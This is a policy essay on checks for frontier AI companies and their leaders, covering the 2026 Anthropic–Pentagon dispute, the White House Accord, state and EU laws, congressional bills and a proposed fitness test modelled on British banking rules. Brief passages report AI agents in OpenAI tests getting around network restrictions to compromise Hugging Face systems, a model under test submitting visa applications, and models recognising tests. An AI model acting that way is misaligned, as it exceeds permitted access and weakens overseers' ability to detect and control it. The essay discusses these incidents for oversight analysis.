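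The heads of frontier developers have a great deal of discretion because their market is growing very fast, their products change every few months and the law leaves them most decisions about their models. Founders with a majority of the votes also don't have to worry about a strong board. Commitments to buy compute limit that discretion, because a developer that owes billions of dollars for chips has to find customers to pay for them.

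Hume made the same exception in 1741. He wrote that checks work regularly in republics that divide power among large assemblies, because the members of one assembly are, on average, about as able and virtuous as those of another. The British crown's power belonged to one person, so the same power might be too great for an able and ambitious king but too little for a weak one. This fits well with Jones and Olken's finding that the deaths of autocrats changed economic growth more than the deaths of democratic leaders did.

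The structural argument works better as advice on how AI companies should be governed than as a description of the ones that exist now. Who leads a company matters less when its rules actually divide power, but when one person can elect the whole board, the structure itself makes that person's character important.

### When rules weaken good motives

The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution written for knaves may crowd out civic virtue. People who feel that the authorities distrust them, or that money has replaced duty, may stop doing what they used to do willingly. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had asked residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. Just over half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the researchers asked again with an offer of compensation.

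Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed at the higher level after they abolished the fine some three months later. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had once felt guilty about making a teacher wait, but came to see the fine as the price of extra time.

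An AI developer could come to see a penalty in the same way. If a company with Anthropic's revenue faced a $1 million fine for skipping a safety test, it would earn the money back in about eight minutes. Its executives might stop asking whether the test matters and start treating the fine as the cost of an earlier release. Staff who took their jobs partly because of the company's mission might also resent rules that assume they are reckless.

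This is a good objection to small fines but a much weaker one to an authority that can stop a release or remove a leader, because a company can't pay to avoid either. The parents in Haifa also had no large reward for being late, whereas AI leaders can gain fortunes and fame by moving faster. Motives that a $3 fine can weaken are unlikely to last for years against incentives that large. But the experiments are still a reason for regulators to explain what a rule is for and to make the penalty large enough to express real disapproval.

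### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested what happens when one AI company refuses a government demand. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under terms that forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which meant the law would set the limits instead of the supplier. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

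President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the designation unprecedented. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives. The company denied this and said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

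OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) noted. Andrew Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the contract. Altman said the agreement respected the same principles on surveillance and the use of force, but OpenAI accepted the standard of lawful use that Anthropic had rejected.

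The military needed several months to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, a system for analysing intelligence, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, since his department was fighting Anthropic in court. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

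People who think structure matters more can point out that Amodei's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining a frontier model under the terms it wanted. A customer needs only one willing supplier. If four other developers could do the work and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one accepted. If each were as likely to accept as to refuse, the chance would be 94%. A law against the two uses would have bound every supplier and the Pentagon, whoever ran the companies.

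Those who think individuals matter can point to the same week, when two developers with similar products and the same customer made different choices. Competition therefore did not force either choice. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue by August. By Anthropic's own account, the punishment cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the company kept growing and sold shares to the public in November, so its leaders had enough discretion to refuse a powerful government without ruining the company.

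The case can't show how much of the refusal was due to Amodei personally. Anthropic had co-founders who shared control, staff who had joined for its safety mission, and a reputation that giving in would have damaged. Another chief executive with the same colleagues might have refused too. The role of individuals is easier to see on the government's side. Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought another model, as customers normally do when they dislike a supplier's terms, and nothing in the structure of his department forced him to go further.

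Michael also thought that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model. Vincent reported that Michael believed the military needs several suppliers because the lead in AI changes so often. So the Pentagon might have brought in OpenAI and xAI even without the dispute, though it would have had no reason to remove Claude.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge each designation separately, and the two courts disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation along with the wider bans. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to ABC News, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying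 Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, Reuters reported. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws, but they support the view that the effect of a rule depends on who applies it. About two weeks before the Washington decision, Michael said in an onstage interview at a defence conference that he thought that court was more "national security-oriented" than the one in San Francisco.

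*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was standing by the designation after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that administration officials were not entirely aligned on Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thought the fight could not have taken this shape in Europe. If so, Amodei's discretion depended on the legal system as well as on his company.

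On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to reconsider the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. A victory for Anthropic would make it safer for the next company to refuse, but the Pentagon could still take its business to a developer that agrees.

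## Checks that could bind companies and their leaders

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because its leaders were willing to and its contract allowed it. Another company's leaders might give in, or might themselves need restraining. The available checks differ greatly in strength, and the same four questions help to compare them: who applies the check, what they can see, whether they can stop a decision, and who can remove them.

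### A definition of control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) defines control as something that identifiable people have. Those people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to act. A warning or an audit isn't control unless someone can act on it. Technical control, such as a working off switch, is separate, and it is useless if nobody has the authority or the time to use it.

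The paper puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if the work goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What should follow once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to examine them?

An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop mechanism that people have used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge than to how many stops occurred, because frequent stops may reflect either a vigilant supervisor or careless earlier work.

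The first proposal is to name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the owner but not the objectors, so that junior staff could object safely. Later reviews would judge how the owner made the decision rather than how it turned out, because leaders judged on outcomes would choose whatever was easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

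The second proposal is a supervisor with the authority to halt some of a company's actions. In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, citing bank supervision as a model, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors, unlike these evaluators, are not paid by the companies they oversee, follow a known procedure for getting from a question to an order, and have the power to act at the end of it. The supervisor they propose would be paid from a pooled fund and could halt any action on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment.

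They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. An incident at OpenAI shows why speed matters. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance before an audit in July. Until then, a supervisor relying on the engineers' understanding would have had little reason to stop anything.

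Rosenbacke and colleagues have not tested their proposed measures at an AI company. They support them with theories of governance and fifty analogies, from football referees to quarantine, which they present as illustrations rather than proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. One of their cases is discouraging because the Swiss regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

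The plan starts with voluntary publication, moves to a contract and ends in law. Publication alone would give no outsider control, as the paper defines it. A contract could, but the paper acknowledges that a developer might simply withdraw if a stop meant losing years of work.

### The White House Accord

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that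 AI companies should police themselves.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the six companies had promised that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then, but they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

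The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they are required to have standards for the auditors to check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had found a similar fault in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, in which audits and comparable safety reports depended on earlier steps that it left out.

Each company also chooses and pays its auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow accounting standards that their clients did not write. Even with those standards, Arthur Andersen took millions from Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The board committee's independence is limited by that of the people who elect it. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors who would supervise them. Anthropic's committee could be stronger because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most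 of the board.

Breaking a public promise can have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and listed companies may not mislead investors. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other vice chairs include Emil Michael, who has spent much of the year defending the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which helped to fund the campaign against AI regulation. A company in Anthropic's position can't easily tell whether a demand from these officials is about safety or an earlier dispute.

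The task force has already asked for more than the Accord contains. In October it told developers to report incidents, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

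Federal agencies can also examine some models before release. An executive order of 2 June set up classified tests by the National Security Agency and a review period before launch, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers participate voluntarily, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gives officials no authority to block a launch. If officials found that a model was dangerous, they might have to rely on persuasion or the kind of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

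### Binding rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use the law to stop a release.

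The law defines an incident narrowly, usually requiring a death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and were in a test, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report in California.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", might not have qualified because he had worked on training models. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who take such warnings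 to the press.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

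The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher.

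The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that an outsider cannot stop anything at most laboratories is therefore too sweeping for models already on sale in Europe, but it is still true of training runs and of models that an American developer uses only internally. The Commission's power is new, and Washington has threatened retaliation over earlier European fines on American technology companies.

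OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident centres on death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

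| Check | Who applies it | What they can see | Can they stop a decision? | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company's staff, auditor and board committee | What the company shows them | Only the board can | The company, or whoever elects its board |
| Review under the June order (voluntary) | Federal security agencies | Models that developers submit | No | The president |
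| SB 53 (binding) | California's attorney general and emergency office | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | No | Voters and the governor |
| RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | New York's attorney general and financial regulator | Similar reports | No | Voters and the governor |
| EU AI Act (binding) | European Commission | Documents and, on request, the model | Yes, for the EU market | The European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission |
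| Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* (proposed) | A team inside the developer | Whatever an employee can see | Yes, for listed actions | An independent body that nobody has founded yet |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and foreign rules repeatedly include the same measures, including requirements to write a safety framework, publish it and assess risks. These duties make companies explain themselves, and a company that misstates its own framework is easier to sue. But the authorities still see mostly what the company has written.

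The thresholds leave out some companies close behind the leading developers. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below both the Californian and European thresholds. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was too low to trigger California's heavier duties.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, a power that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide. None would override stronger state laws.

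Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute used for leading models kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about elevenfold in that time.

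Medical devices are the closest American precedent for approving AI before sale. Rost counted more than 1,250 authorised devices that use AI by early 2025. Most were narrow systems that reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI. This record shows that approval can work for software, but not that officials could judge a model that does thousands of different tasks and sometimes recognises when it is being tested.

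The bills are weakest on the fourth question. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, so a regulator in that department would have little protection from a president who wanted to help one developer or punish another. Putting the regulator in a commission might not be enough, since Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. Written standards, published reasons for decisions and quick appeals to a court would help more than choosing a commission over a department.

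### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has asked for laws of this kind several times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In a framework published at the same time, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and answer to an agency able to act on the results. Quartz (2026) reported that the agency could block or delay a release.

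In November Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

A 90-day wait is nearly as long as the best open-weight model's lag behind the leader in early December, which was 93 days. American developers could continue their research during the wait, so they would not lose their whole lead. But if Chinese developers did not wait too, American developers would have little room for such delays.

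Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". In October, he criticized a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He also objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

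Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If compliance cost every developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue on it, while a company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would spend almost half. Anthropic also has the leading public model, so a rule that slowed everyone might preserve its lead.

The June framework partly addresses Sacks's objection. Quartz reported that the framework would cover a company only if it passed the compute threshold and also either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt however much compute it used. Sacks's objection would be stronger if the later draft dropped those conditions. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's September call to slow down, and they would have little reason to protect Anthropic from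 competition with their own companies. But they could all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

Other critics want regulation but don't want Amodei to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, and called this a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject new rules but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic received the proposals coolly.

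Congress can consider who would bear the burden of each provision without determining Amodei's motives, which nobody can settle. A power to block the largest training runs would affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic. Congress could exempt small companies from paperwork, which burdens them most.

### How Britain examines bankers

All these rules apply to companies, but British banking law also covers the people who run them. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016.

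In the UK, a bank must get approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority before it appoints a chief executive, a finance chief or another senior manager. The regulators judge whether the candidate is "fit and proper" by considering their honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence, and their financial soundness. They consider financial soundness because someone deep in debt may be easier to corrupt. The bank checks criminal records and asks former employers for references covering six years. It must also reassess each manager's fitness at least once a year.

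The application includes a statement of what the person will be responsible for, and the bank keeps a map of who is in charge of what. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but changed this before the regime began. Penalties range from public criticism to fines and a ban from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

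The case of the bank TSB shows how duties assigned to named executives work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier that did the work.

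The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, was about candour. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but let him keep his post. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority banned him over a letter he had approved, which Barclays sent it in 2019. The letter stated that he did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley denied acting without integrity. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the accompanying fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. As in John Browne's case at BP, the statement was relevant even though it concerned a private relationship.

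British regulators have sometimes reached further into private life. In 2014, under the earlier rules, they banned an asset manager who had repeatedly travelled to work without paying the full train fare. The experiments with schoolchildren suggest that his fare evasion is weak evidence of how he would treat clients. In 2021 a tribunal reviewed the ban on a financial adviser convicted of a child sex offence and found that the regulator had not adequately connected the crime to his work. It still upheld the ban, mainly because he had not been open with the regulator.

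The evidence that the regime improves conduct is encouraging but thin. In an evaluation published in December 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms may hesitate to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work, and there were no similar British banks outside the regime for comparison. Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers, which could mean that managers are more careful or that cases are too hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed changes meant to halve the regime's administrative burden, after firms complained about slow approvals and paperwork.

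Punishment under a fitness test is also slow. Nearly six years passed between Barclays' letter and the tribunal's decision on Staley. An AI developer could release a dozen generations of models in that time, so the test could not replace the power to stop a particular decision.

### A fitness test for AI leaders

A version for frontier developers could keep the British structure and change what it examines.

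| Element | What it could cover at an AI developer | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The chief executive, the heads of research, safety and security, and anyone with a large block of votes | Officials could delay a critic's appointment |
| Fitness | Candour with directors and regulators, financial conflicts, understanding of the main risks | Officials could treat unwelcome opinions as bad character |
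| Named duties | Who approves releases, protects model weights, monitors AI agents and reports incidents | Leaders could assign the most dangerous duties to a subordinate |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, a ban from senior posts | A president could threaten to remove a leader |

The test needs to cover owners too, because a test for executives alone would not reach a founder who gave up the title but kept the votes. British law already requires anyone who wants 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes to get approval, and regulators consider that person's reputation. A similar rule for AI companies would cover Zuckerberg, Musk and probably the company through which Anthropic's founders hold their 50.1%.

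The best evidence of fitness would be how a leader has behaved in similar work: whether past safety reports were accurate, whether the leader kept published commitments, and whether the leader gave directors and staff the same account. A leader's beliefs about how AI will turn out and most of their private life should be off limits.

A British bank that dismisses a senior manager must tell the regulators why. Under such a regime, OpenAI's directors would have had to give their reasons for firing Altman in November 2023 to an authority that could demand Ilya Sutskever's memo, question Mira Murati and hear Altman's reply. The employees might still have revolted, but a regulator with no money at stake would have examined the evidence.

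The examiner would make mistakes. The board in the earlier example judged 70% of candidates correctly. It would reject 14 of the 20 dangerous candidates but also 24 of the 80 safe ones, so nearly two-thirds of the people it rejected would have done no harm. Only a few dozen people have led frontier research, so rejecting safe candidates could be a serious loss. A regulator could reject fewer of them by refusing approval only on strong evidence, but it would then approve more of the dangerous ones.

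Political abuse is the greater danger. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could cut off Anthropic's government business but could not remove Amodei, its chief executive. A judge later found that the administration wanted to make an example of the company. If an official who answered to the president had run a fitness test, the administration could also have threatened to declare Amodei unfit. Rivals could feed rumours to the examiners, as Altman's opponents did to reporters, and an administration friendly to a reckless founder could approve him anyway.

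American law already lets federal regulators remove bank officers for serious misconduct, so a similar power over AI company leaders would have a precedent. It would need examiners with fixed terms, criteria that Congress wrote in advance, charges that the leader could see and answer, and an independent tribunal that could rehear the whole case, as Staley's did. If Congress could not secure those conditions, it would do better to begin with named duties and honest reporting, which give no official the power to choose who runs an AI company.
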